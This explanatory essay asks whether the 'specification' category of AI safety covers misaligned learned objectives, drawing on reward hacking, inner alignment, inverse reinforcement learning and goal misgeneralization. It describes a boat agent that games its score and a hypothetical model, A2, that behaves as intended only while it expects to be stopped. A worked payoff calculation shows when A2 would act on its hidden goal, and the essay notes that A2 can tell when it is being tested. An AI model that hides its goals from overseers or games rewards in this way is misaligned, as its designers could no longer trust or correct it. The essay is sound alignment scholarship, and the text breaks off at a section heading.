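# Does the specification category of AI safety already cover misaligned learned objectives?

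## Ideal, design and revealed specifications

In AI safety, specification is the task of conveying to a machine learning system what its designers want it to do. Designers can seldom write this down in full, so they train the system on something simpler, such as a score to maximize. The trained system's behaviour can depart from both the score and what the designers want. In 2018, researchers at the AI company DeepMind named three kinds of specification. The ideal specification is a hypothetical full description of what the designers want. The design specification is the objective they use to build the system. The revealed specification is the objective that best describes what the system does.

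The scheme clearly covers cases where designers pick the wrong score. It is less clear whether it also covers a system that trains on the right score but learns to pursue something else, partly because researchers have used the word "specification" in more than one way.

### Reward, policy, training and distribution shift

Most of the examples come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent, a program that acts in an environment such as a game, takes a series of actions and receives numerical rewards. The reward function is the rule that sets these rewards. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) write it as $R(s,a)$, a real number for every pair of a state $s$ and an action $a$. In several of their small grid-shaped test worlds, the agent gets −1 for each step and +50 for reaching a goal cell, so a short route to the goal earns more than a long one.

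A policy is the agent's way of choosing actions. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) defines it as a mapping from the agent's history (everything it has done and observed) to a probability distribution over its next action. The policy is easy to confuse with the reward function, and much of what follows depends on distinguishing them. Designers write the reward function, and training produces the policy.

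*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes training as gradually adjusting a model's parameters, the numbers that make up the model, so that it does better on the objective its designers specified. The adjustments respond only to situations that occur during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains that, as a result, two settings of the parameters, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, can both score well on the training data but make the model behave differently elsewhere. Whether training arrives at $\theta_1$ or $\theta_2$ depends on the model's built-in tendencies and on chance factors such as its random starting values.

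"Elsewhere" matters because of distribution shift, a difference between the situations an agent met in training and those it meets later. In one of the gridworlds, the agent learns to get past a lake of lava by a bridge, which is one cell higher or lower in the test. The two learning algorithms that Leike and colleagues tried there averaged −72.5 and −78.5 in the test, with agents running straight at the lava or bumping into the same wall for a whole episode.

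### The 2018 scheme

On 27 September 2018, Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues opened DeepMind's safety research blog with a post, "Building safe artificial intelligence", that divided technical AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. Vika (2018) announced the blog on the forum LessWrong in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, and quoted the post's fairly modest claim that the three areas cover a "sufficiently wide spectrum to provide a useful categorisation". CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, later used the same categories in its overview of the field. In that overview, robustness means that a system stays within safe limits even in unfamiliar settings, assurance means that human operators can analyse and understand it, and specification means that its behaviour matches its designer's intentions.

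The ideal, design and revealed specifications belong to the specification category. Shah and colleagues, following the 2018 post, summarise them as "wishes", "blueprint" and "behaviour".

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) gives the usual example, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course. The OpenAI researchers used the score as the reward, assuming it was a good enough measure of racing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movements to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent more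 than human players.

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, gives all three specifications for the boat race. The ideal specification was "win the race", the design specification was "collect as many points as possible", and the revealed specification was crashing repeatedly and failing to finish. The last of these describes what the boat did and isn't quite an objective. Rudner and Toner likewise use "revealed specification" for the observed behaviour. Shah and colleagues use it for the objective that best describes what happens, so someone has to infer that objective from the boat's circling. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, is the formal way to do this. The inference looks easy for the boat, which circles for points.

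Problems can arise at two points between the three specifications, and the 2018 scheme counts both as specification problems. It calls a difference between the ideal and design specifications a design problem. Rudner and Toner imagine a robot that should carry a mug from one place to another within a certain time, without breaking the mug or anything else. Its designers might reward it for keeping a certain distance from other objects and penalize it for slowness or for putting the mug in the wrong place. This formula uses distance as a more or less accurate proxy for avoiding breakage, and whatever the proxy misses is a design problem.

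In this scheme, a difference between the design and revealed specifications is called an emergent problem. The standard example is tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that computes its reward. Super Mario World lets a player execute arbitrary code from inside the game. Leike and colleagues point out in the reward-modeling paper that an agent could, in theory, use this to program itself a higher score, though they concede that existing examples of this kind are somewhat contrived.

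The boat race illustrates the gap between the ideal and design specifications, but not a gap between the design and revealed specifications. The agent did what the reward function rewarded, and did it better than people do. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato et al., 2020), which includes the boat among about 60 collected examples, attributes such behaviour to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm.

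### Learned objectives, and outer and inner alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a good example in a thought experiment. An agent trains on mazes, and its reward is 1 if it reaches a door and 0 otherwise. All the doors in training happen to be red, so on those mazes the reward function is equivalent to one that gives 1 for reaching something red. If the agent is then put in mazes with blue doors and with red objects that are not doors, it might go reliably to the blue doors, go just as reliably to the red objects, or fail to do anything sensible. If it goes reliably to the red objects, the agent is competent and nothing is wrong with the reward function, yet the agent pursues something its designers never asked for.

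Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search. The learning algorithm is an optimizer, and the criterion it selects by is the base objective, which is the same thing as the design specification. Sometimes the trained network may be an optimizer too. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below", and its objective the mesa-objective. "Learned objective" is a looser term for the objective a trained system represents and uses to choose its actions, if it has one, whether or not the system searches internally.

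The terms outer and inner alignment come from the same paper. Outer alignment is the problem of closing the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intend. Inner alignment is the problem of closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. The boat race is an outer alignment failure. The maze agent that heads for red objects is an inner alignment failure if it actually searches for ways to reach them.

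Hubinger and colleagues also define a behavioural objective, the one a system appears to optimize. It corresponds to the revealed specification, but the two vocabularies do not match completely.

| 2018 scheme | Hubinger and colleagues | Boat race | Red-door maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal specification | Programmers' intended goal | Finish fast and ahead of the others | Reach the door |
| Design specification | Base objective | Points for hitting targets | 1 for reaching a door, 0 otherwise |
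| No counterpart | Mesa-objective, if there is one | Unknown | Reach something red (by supposition) |
| Revealed specification | Behavioural objective | Points, by circling | Reach something red |

After training, the agent's actions no longer depend on the base objective. They depend on whatever the agent has learned, which in a mesa-optimizer includes the mesa-objective, and the mesa-objective then produces the behavioural objective. The 2018 scheme covers the resulting behaviour but has no term for the mesa-objective, so that row has no counterpart. Shah and colleagues nevertheless map one vocabulary directly onto the other, saying that a discrepancy between the ideal and design specifications leads to outer misalignment and a discrepancy between the design and revealed specifications leads to inner misalignment. They can do so more easily because they drop the requirement that the system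 search internally, or even represent a goal at all.

### What researchers have meant by a specification problem

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* gives the widest definition. Misspecification occurs whenever the revealed specification diverges from the ideal one, that is, whenever a system fails to do what its creators intended. This definition covers both the maze agent and an agent that never learned to steer.

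The legal article's definition is close to the 2018 scheme's usage, but the two can give different results. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a weaker learning algorithm may miss the loophole in a flawed reward and so behave more as its designers hoped. Suppose a boat agent too weak to find the lagoon had driven round the course and won. Its revealed specification would match the ideal one, so there would be no problem under the legal article's definition. Under the 2018 scheme, which compares neighbouring specifications, there would still be a bad reward function and an agent whose behaviour some other objective describes better.

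A narrower usage is just as old. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, every test world has a reward function $R$ that the agent observes and a hidden performance function $R^*$ that captures what the designers want. Leike and colleagues call a case a specification problem if the two functions differ and a robustness problem if they are identical. By that rule, the maze agent has a robustness problem, since its reward was right.

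The 2018 reward-modeling paper uses the narrow sense, though it cites the DeepMind post. Its "design specification problems" arise when the agent's incentives are out of line with the user's intentions, for example when it has incentives to resist the off switch, ignore side effects, or cheat when no supervisor is present. Leike and colleagues argue that a correct reward function would in principle remove the whole class. Let $H$ be the set of histories in which the agent behaves acceptably. If $H$ is not empty, there is a reward function whose optimal policies always stay inside it, for instance one that rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to $H$. The argument is trivial, as they admit, and does not show whether anyone could learn such a function from a realistic amount of data. But it does make clear that a design specification problem, in their sense,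 is one that a good enough reward function would solve. They separately list the possibility that an agent with a correct reward still ends up acting on something else, which they call the "reward-result gap".

The CSET brief by Rudner and Toner falls between the two usages. I think its definitions are broad but its examples are narrow. Nearly all its cases are flawed proxies. Amazon's résumé-screening tool, for example, learned to favour applicants who resembled past hires because its designers had used past hires as the model of a good candidate. The brief also follows the narrow usage when it says that a system with a well-specified objective can still fail in ways unrelated to specification. Yet its test of a good design specification is whether the revealed specification matches the ideal one. Among the obstacles to finding such a design specification, it includes the fact that machine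 learning systems struggle to achieve even simple objectives that require many sequential decisions. That is a failure of learning, which a better objective would not necessarily fix.

Other work draws the boundary of specification differently. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* takes its categories partly from the 2018 post but replaces specification with "reward learning", meaning methods for teaching a system what its objective should be. That category excludes the maze agent. Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" more broadly, to cover the choice of training environment as well as the reward. On that reading, a set of mazes with only red doors is arguably a badly specified task, however good the reward function. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) separates specifying the desired behaviour from designing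 a system that meets the specification and from verifying that it does. It places reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in a reward) under specification. A system that learns the wrong goal from a correct reward would seem to belong under design.

Whether the specification category already covers a system that learned a different objective from the one it trained on depends on how "specification problem" is defined. If it means a flawed design specification, the category excludes the maze agent, because the agent's reward has no flaw. If it means any mismatch between what designers want and what the system does, the category includes the agent, because it walks past a blue door towards something red. Neither answer helps much with repairing a misbehaving agent.

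The 2018 scheme counts the design-revealed gap as part of specification, so it can include the maze agent. But it identifies that gap by behaviour, and a learned objective is a fact about the inside of a system. In the training mazes, where every door is red, an agent that seeks doors behaves the same as one that seeks red things. The remedies also differ, since the boat needed a new reward function, while the maze agent could keep its reward function but would need mazes with doors of other colours.

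## How an objective is inferred from behaviour

An objective is harder to infer from most behaviour than from the boat's circling. Ordinary reinforcement learning produces a policy from a reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain a given policy.

### From a policy back to a reward function

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the basic problem as finding the reward function that makes a given policy optimal in a known environment. The environment includes everything except the reward: the states, the actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

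The observer picks a candidate reward function $R$, which gives a number for each state. The next step is to calculate $V$, the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state if it keeps following the observed policy $\pi$:

$$V = (I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$$

Here $P_\pi$ is the table of transition probabilities under $\pi$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The candidate survives if, for every action $a$ and in every state,

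$$(P_\pi - P_a)\,V \ge 0$$

In words, the agent's chosen action leads to states worth at least as much, on average, as those any other action would lead to. The test comes from early work on the problem by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell.

An agent in a corridor of three cells, A, B and C, always moves right and stays at C once it gets there. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. If a candidate reward function gives a reward of 1 per step only at C, the three cells have values of 8.1, 9 and 10, moving right is always optimal, and the candidate fits the behaviour. If it gives a reward of 1 only at B, C has a value of 0 and B has a value of 1, so an optimal agent would turn back from C, and the candidate does not fit. A function that gives 0.5 at B and 1 at C also fits. So does one that gives no reward anywhere, because every policy is then optimal.

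Leike and colleagues use this kind of inference to define the reward-result gap. In their reward-modeling proposal, the agent's rewards come from a reward model that learns from a user's feedback, so the reward model is the design specification. The reward-result gap is the difference between this model and the reward function that "perfect" inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the agent's policy, which is the function the agent seems to be optimizing. The reward-result gap is therefore the design-revealed gap, with a method for inferring the revealed specification. Hubinger and colleagues use the same method to define the behavioural objective.

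"Perfect" presumably removes one practical difficulty, that real observers see only some episodes and not the whole policy. It doesn't help with the corridor, where several reward functions fit the behaviour even though the observer knows the policy completely. It also leaves open how the agent's behaviour relates to its reward. The corridor calculation assumes that the agent is optimal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call any such assumption a behavioural model and point out that the inference needs one. This matters for the reward-result gap because, according to Leike and colleagues, some of it comes from agents that never found the best policy, for instance because they explored too little. If such an agent spends the episode bumping into a wall, an observer who assumes it is optimal will infer a reward for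 bumping into walls.

### Bottle caps

Hubinger and colleagues note that every system arguably has a behavioural objective, including bricks and bottle caps. For a system that isn't an optimizer, the objective may be no more than "1 if the actions are the ones the system in fact takes, 0 otherwise". A bottle cap is perfectly optimal by that standard, because the objective assigns 1 to whatever it does.

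The bottle cap example comes from Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, which credits it to Abram Demski. Filan argues against a definition on which a system optimizes an objective to the extent that the objective reaches much higher values than it would if the system did not exist or did something random. This definition makes a bottle cap an optimizer, because a bottle keeps far more water in with a cap than without one. Filan concedes that this example isn't very compelling, because one can rule out the cap by saying that "a rigid object of a certain shape" describes it more simply than any goal does. The second example is Filan's own liver, which is too complicated to rule out in this way. Without it Filan could not earn money, and given how the rest of the body works, it is hard to think of anything the liver could do that would make Filan's bank balance much higher. Yet it seems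 wrong to say that the liver is optimizing the balance. Filan concluded that a definition of optimization should refer to the algorithm inside the system, but in a later review of the post knew of no definition that did this successfully.

The trivial objective makes "revealed specification" a weak concept unless something else constrains it. An agent stuck against a wall has a revealed specification of this kind, and it differs from the design specification, but the difference shows only that the agent is not doing what the reward function rewards. The trivial objective also cannot be used to predict behaviour, because working out which actions satisfy it in a new maze requires already knowing what the agent will do there. By contrast, someone who has never seen the agent in a particular maze can use "reach something red" to guess where it will go.

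### The red-door maze with numbers

In the red-door maze, the two candidate objectives pay as follows.

| Where the episode ends | "Reach a door" | "Reach something red" |
|---|---|---|
| Training: red door | 1 | 1 |
| Test: blue door | 1 | 0 |
| Test: red object that is not a door | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the agent reaches the door in 950 of 1,000 training mazes, and so scores 950 on both objectives. An agent that seeks doors and an equally skilled agent that seeks red things would produce this record with the same probability, so the record doesn't change the odds between them. An observer who initially thought the two equally likely should still think so, however many training mazes the agent runs.

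Suppose we test the agent in mazes that each contain a blue door and a red object, and that an agent with either objective ends up at its own target 90 percent of the time and at the other one 10 percent of the time. A red-seeking agent is then nine times as likely as a door-seeking agent to end an episode at the red object. Three episodes that end there favour the red-seeking objective by 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1. An observer might reasonably favour doors at first, because the reward was for reaching doors. Even if the observer starts at 99 to 1 in favour of doors, three such episodes shift the odds to about 7 to 1 in favour of red, and a fourth shifts them to about 66 to 1.

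A few episodes can show that the agent is not seeking doors, but more are needed to show that it is seeking anything, because unfamiliar colours may simply have confused it. If a confused agent is equally likely to end up at either object, it will go to the red one three times in a row in one case out of eight. Three red endings favour the red-seeking hypothesis over confusion by only about 6 to 1, while ten in a row favour it by more than 350 to 1.

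The test also compares only the candidate objectives that the observer thought of. An agent that avoids blue things would produce the same ten endings. To tell it apart from an agent that seeks red things, the observer would need another kind of maze, such as one with a green door and a red ball.

### Which ambiguities more evidence removes

Amin and Singh distinguish two reasons why behaviour does not determine the reward function. One is representational unidentifiability, where different reward functions express the same incentives. If $R$ accounts for the behaviour, so does $\alpha R + c$ for any positive $\alpha$ and any constant $c$, in every possible environment. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh also include the constant reward function in this category, since it is compatible with any behaviour. No experiment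 can remove this ambiguity, but it is harmless except in the case of the constant function.

Experimental unidentifiability is the kind that matters for the maze agent. It occurs when two reward functions both explain the behaviour in the environments the observer has tried, but would lead to different behaviour in others. In Amin and Singh's illustration, an agent in a walled grid always takes a shortest path to a square $x$. It may be that only $x$ is rewarding, or that another square, $y$, is also slightly rewarding and the agent passes through it whenever doing so adds no steps. Moving the walls reveals that the agent prefers $y$ when $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ is at most 4 steps away.

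Amin and Singh prove that if the observer can arrange the environment freely, a small number of experiments removes all the experimental ambiguity, to any chosen precision. The number grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. The observer first makes the agent choose between pairs of states, halving the list of candidates for the best state each time, and finds the worst state in the same way. The observer then offers the agent a choice between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and the worst, adjusting the odds until the agent's choice switches. If the observer can only build walls, the result is less complete, but using several environments still helps a lot. In simulations on 10-by-10 grids, one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. The best estimate from any single maze still had an error of more than 5 on its worst square.

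Later work mapped what remains open when the environment stays fixed. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, assume unlimited data and ask exactly which changes to a reward function leave the behaviour as it was. One such change is potential shaping. It gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$ and replaces $R(s,a,s')$ with

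$$R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

so that the agent receives a bonus on entering a state and pays it back on leaving. Over a whole episode the bonuses cancel, apart from a term for the starting state, which the agent cannot affect. Another change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. For an agent that makes mistakes, but makes costly ones less often according to a known formula, these two changes are the only ones that behaviour cannot detect. A perfectly optimal agent reveals less. Its choices show which actions are best but not by how much, so more reward functions fit them.

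Two of their results apply to the maze agent. First, when an observer sees only an optimal agent's episodes, the reward in states the agent never visits is effectively unconstrained, except that it must not give the agent a reason to go there. No training maze contains a blue door, so training episodes leave the reward for reaching one almost entirely unconstrained. The second result concerns an environment whose dynamics change so that some actions lead to different outcomes. For those actions, a reward function that fits the old environment perfectly can have any average value in the new one. This result assumes that the reward can vary with the state an action leads to. Under that assumption, a perfect fit in training may not guarantee anything about deployment.

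All of this assumes that the observer knows how rational the agent is. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes an agent as a reward function and a planner, where the planner turns the reward function into a policy and contains all of the agent's biases and mistakes. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. A planner that ignores its input and always produces the observed policy is enough to prove this.

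Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out these absurd pairs, because some of them are about as simple as any explanation of the policy can be. One combines a reward of zero with the planner that ignores rewards. Another combines a planner that always takes the largest immediate reward with a reward function that gives 1 for exactly the action the agent takes, which is also the bottle cap's objective. Worse, any sensible pair has a counterpart of similar complexity, with the opposite reward function and a planner that reverses the reward before acting on it. Observing the agent in more environments need not help either, because a suitable planner can account for whatever the agent does there.

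Armstrong and Mindermann write about human preferences, but their mathematics applies to any policy. For the maze agent, the alternative explanation is not particularly absurd. An agent that goes to red objects may have learned the wrong goal, which is to reach something red. Or it may have learned the right goal, which is to reach doors, but mistake red things for doors because every door it met in training was red. Its behaviour could look the same either way, even over ten thousand test episodes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer has to bring in assumptions about the planner or the reward that do not come from the behaviour.

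### Agents and devices

A test for whether a system pursues any goal at all has to build in such assumptions. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing a system. A device description gives the system's reactions to inputs directly, while an agent description gives the function the system optimizes. The paper illustrates the difference with examples from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo is easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win" is short and a list of its weights is enormous.

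Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use this comparison to separate an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal from one that has stopped working. Let $\tau$ be a trajectory, the record of what the system did. They calculate the probability of $\tau$ under two mixtures:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

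The agent mixture runs through every reward function $R$ on a list, asks how probable the trajectory would be for an agent pursuing it, and weights the answer by $\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$, the prior probability of that function. The device mixture does the same for every fixed policy $d$. If the observer considers agents and devices equally likely beforehand, the probability that the system is an agent is

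$$\frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)+p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}$$

Under their definition, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the test environment and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger on average than $p_{\text{dev}}$ for its trajectories there. The same calculation gives a probability for each reward function on the list, which provides an estimate of the behavioural objective.

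Langosco and colleagues tried this on a 20-by-20 gridworld. The list of objectives contained "reach this square" for each accessible square, plus reaching the goal wherever it was. An agent took a best step towards its target except when it made an error, and the calculation averaged over all possible error rates. A device could react only to the type of cell in front of it and to its own last move. The researchers generated the trajectories by rule to imitate four kinds of policy, rather than taking them from trained networks.

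| Policy | Behaviour | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In training conditions | Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | Goes to the usual place although the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | Moves at random unless it happens on a memorized path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
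| Robust | Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

A smaller number in the middle columns means a more probable trajectory. The misgeneralizing policy heads for one square from any starting point, which is easy to describe as a goal and hard to describe as a set of reactions to the cell in front. Neither description suits the random moves well, but the device description suits them slightly better. The robust and misgeneralizing policies both have a 0.9999 probability of agency, so that probability alone does not reveal a wrong goal. The definition relies on the low reward to identify one.

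The result shows that the definition sorts clear cases correctly in a world small enough for the calculation. This success depends largely on the list of objectives, which leaves out the bottle cap's objective. If the list included "do exactly what this policy does" for every policy, the agent mixture could reproduce any device, and the comparison would no longer distinguish agents from devices. Choosing a list is easy in a gridworld where every plausible goal is a square, but Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it is generally hard to define a useful prior over objectives.

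Orseau and colleagues show how much the inference can depend on the prior. One standard prior gives each computer program a weight that halves with every additional bit of length. Under this prior, a device description can include an interpreter that runs agents, so describing any agent as a device takes at most a fixed number of extra bits, however long the trajectory. Another prior also penalizes programs for running time. This creates the opposite problem, because the penalty doesn't count the planning in agent descriptions, so everything may start to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest correcting for this with a heavier length penalty on goals.

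The other obstacle is computation. The most faithful way to calculate $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)$ would be to train a learning algorithm on each $R$ on the list and see how often it produces the trajectory. Langosco and colleagues call this intractable in practice, and even simpler versions quickly become intractable in large environments. In their video-game experiments, including CoinRun, they instead proposed a plausible objective for each agent and checked it against the agent's behaviour.

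### Goals relative to a setting

Shah and colleagues count a system's behaviour as consistent with a goal in a given setting if the system performs the corresponding task well there without further tuning. A goal that fits the behaviour in training is a training goal, and one that fits it in the test is a test goal. A system can have several of each. They say that goals in this sense depend on the environment, so there is no unique revealed objective, and they do not look for a single underlying reward function.

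For a maze agent that goes to red objects, "reach a door" and "reach something red" are both training goals, but only the second is a test goal. Whether the agent's revealed specification differs from its design specification therefore depends on which mazes it is in. The two match in the training mazes, where the reward function describes the agent's behaviour as well as anything else does, but differ in the test mazes, even though the agent has not changed.

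Amin and Singh's method needs a stronger assumption, that one reward function lies behind the behaviour in every environment. The method combines several environments by keeping only the reward functions that fit the behaviour in all of them. A trained network might go to red objects in small mazes and to doors in large ones. An observer could still cover both cases with a single function that rewards going to red objects in small mazes and to doors in large ones, and could add a clause for each new exception. But with every clause, the function predicts less about mazes the observer has not yet tried and becomes more like the bottle cap's objective.

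## Whether a wrong learned objective always shows as a gap

An agent that has learned to seek red things has the wrong objective in every maze, but it shows a design-revealed gap in only some of them. The usual reason for putting wrong learned objectives in the specification category is that the category contains the design-revealed gap, but this reason holds only if a wrong learned objective always produces such a gap.

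### The argument for inclusion

Hubinger and colleagues come close to saying that a wrong learned objective always shows as a gap. They call the problem of misaligned mesa-optimizers "a kind of reward-result gap". In their explanation, the mesa-objective only has to produce good results on the training tasks, so it can differ from the base objective, and that difference then carries through to the behavioural objective.

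Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as an analogy. Evolution roughly selects organisms for genetic fitness. Most organisms, such as plants, follow heuristics that evolution has selected and aren't trying to achieve anything. Human brains do pursue goals, but few people care how common their genes become. Someone who decides not to have children is competently pursuing a human goal but doing badly by the standard of genetic fitness. They warn that the analogy will not survive intense scrutiny, and use it only to show that such a chain can exist.

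Strictly, the wrong objective in the chain is a cause of the reward-result gap, not an example of it, because Leike and colleagues defined that gap by the reward function one would infer from behaviour. The wrong objective can therefore be present without producing a gap. Hubinger and colleagues allow for this when they call a mesa-optimizer pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on past training data but not reliably elsewhere. Such a system may behave correctly until its circumstances change.

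Shah and colleagues assign the gap between the design and revealed specifications to inner misalignment or goal misgeneralization, and for them it is nearly true by definition that the specification category includes misaligned learned objectives. They say a model's goal has misgeneralized if, in the test setting, the model is capable of the intended task but its behaviour fits some other goal instead of the intended one. Every such case involves a gap. But a model whose test behaviour fits the intended goal does not count, regardless of its internal workings.

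The substantive argument is therefore the causal one, which depends on several premises. Suppose a system has a learned objective that differs from its design specification, and pursues it competently, so that it generally takes the actions that best serve that objective. Suppose also that the behaviour under consideration includes situations where different actions would best serve the two objectives. In those situations the learned objective describes the system's behaviour better than the design specification does, so there is a gap.

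A system with no learned objective is not a counterexample to the claim that a wrong objective always shows as a gap, since it has no wrong objective to detect. But it may still show a gap, which makes it harder to infer a wrong objective from a gap. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, a forum post on how to make the problem mathematically precise, considers several definitions of the systems to worry about. One ignores their internals and treats unwanted behaviour after deployment as ordinary generalization error. This allows the use of existing learning theory but, as the post acknowledges, leaves out all the details of inner alignment. Another definition requires an explicit representation of the goal, on the intuition that a system could not competently pursue an unintended goal in new situations with only a stock of responses to particular old ones. The post says this intuition needs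 further research. If it is right, coherent misbehaviour is good evidence of a learned objective.

### Situations that never arise, and systems that wait for them

The two objectives may agree in every observed situation. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. Alice usually met her friends in restaurants, so "book a restaurant" and "book whatever Alice prefers" led to the same bookings. When the pandemic starts and Alice asks for a video call, a system with the restaurant goal tries to talk her out of it. The system had the same wrong goal the year before, but its behavior showed no gap. Many features of the world always stay fixed during training in this way, and nobody has a complete list of them.

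The scheduler does not hide its goal, and a change in circumstances exposes it. Shah and colleagues also describe a system that would avoid exposure. They compare two very knowledgeable and intelligent models. A1 performs its task as the designers intended. A2 pursues some undesired goal, but it knows that the designers may shut it down if it acts badly, which would prevent it from achieving that goal, so it also performs the task as intended. Even if the scoring function is good, A1 and A2 behave identically throughout training, so the score does not favor either model.

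Some invented numbers show when the two would come apart. Suppose A2 gains 10 units of whatever it is after if it acts on its goal and nobody stops it, nothing if somebody does, and 1 unit if it quietly does its task. If $p$ is the probability that somebody stops it, acting on the goal pays when

$$10(1-p) > 1$$

which means when $p$ is below 0.9. A thousand tests in which A2 puts its chance of being stopped at 95 percent will all show a model doing its job. What counts is A2's own estimate of $p$, so a test that A2 recognizes as a test reveals nothing, even if the testers have left the room.

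So A2 has no design-revealed gap on any data that the designers have observed. Inclusion holds only if the revealed specification covers how the system would act in all possible situations, including ones that nobody ever stages, which stretches the idea considerably. For Shah and colleagues, the revealed objective is the one that best describes "what actually happens". On their definitions, A2 has the intended goal as a training goal, and it becomes a case of goal misgeneralization only in a test setting that brings out the other goal. For Hubinger and colleagues, if A2 works by internal search, it is misaligned as soon as it has the wrong mesa-objective. The two sets of definitions give the same verdict on the maze agent but different verdicts on A2 for as long as it behaves as intended.

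Even the wider reading depends on what "best" means. If A2 departs from its task in one situation in a million, the design specification still describes 99.9999 percent of its behaviour correctly and might easily count as the best description. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* raises the same problem with guarantees of low average error, which still allow an error inserted at a very important moment. To catch A2, the revealed specification must fit every situation or give more weight to those where more is at stake.

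Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests a way to include A2 without relying on a gap in behaviour. It traces misalignment to a specification that is either incorrect, as in the boat race, or underspecified, meaning that several goals fit it on the training data but differ on new data. Any training process that cannot distinguish A1 from A2 is underspecified in this sense. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) adopts Krakovna and colleagues' broad sense of "specification" and extends it to include the learning algorithm. It places a designer's mistakes in any part of the specification in the gap between the ideal and design specifications.

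This makes it easy, perhaps too easy, to include wrong learned objectives in the specification category. Any finite set of training data leaves some questions open, so almost every failure in a new situation would become a specification problem, even when the system pursues no goal. Including wrong objectives this way also moves them out of the design-revealed gap, where the original argument had put them.

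### Right and wrong goals with a faulty map

An agent's competence can also fail, and that failure may look like a wrong objective or hide one. Suppose an agent plans its route using a learned map. In a new maze, the left corridor leads to a red ball and the right corridor to a blue door, but the agent's map swaps the two.

| Corridor taken | What the agent expects | What it reaches | Design: "reach a door" | Alternative: "reach something red" |
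|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Blue door | Red ball | 0 | 1 |
| Right | Red ball | Blue door | 1 | 0 |

An agent whose learned objective is to reach a door takes the left corridor and scores 0. Its behaviour fits "reach something red", but it has no inner misalignment, because its designers trained it on the objective it learned. A second agent, whose learned objective is to reach something red, pursues that wrong objective badly. It takes the right corridor, ends up at the door and scores 1, so it shows no gap in this maze.

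An observer who knew the map was faulty could infer both agents' goals correctly. Correcting the map would also distinguish them, because the door-seeking agent's score would rise from 0 to 1 and the red-seeking agent's would fall from 1 to 0. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes the general point about agents that plan with one model to predict the results of their actions and another to evaluate those results. Better predictions should reduce incompetent behaviour. But if the model that evaluates results has a systematic bias, better predictions can make matters worse, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

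The red-seeking agent is less of a problem for the argument for inclusion than A2 is. Its two errors cancel only where its map is wrong in this way, so a few mazes that it has mapped correctly would expose its wrong objective. It still shows that an agent may behave well in a particular test by luck.

### A flawed reward and a fortunate goal

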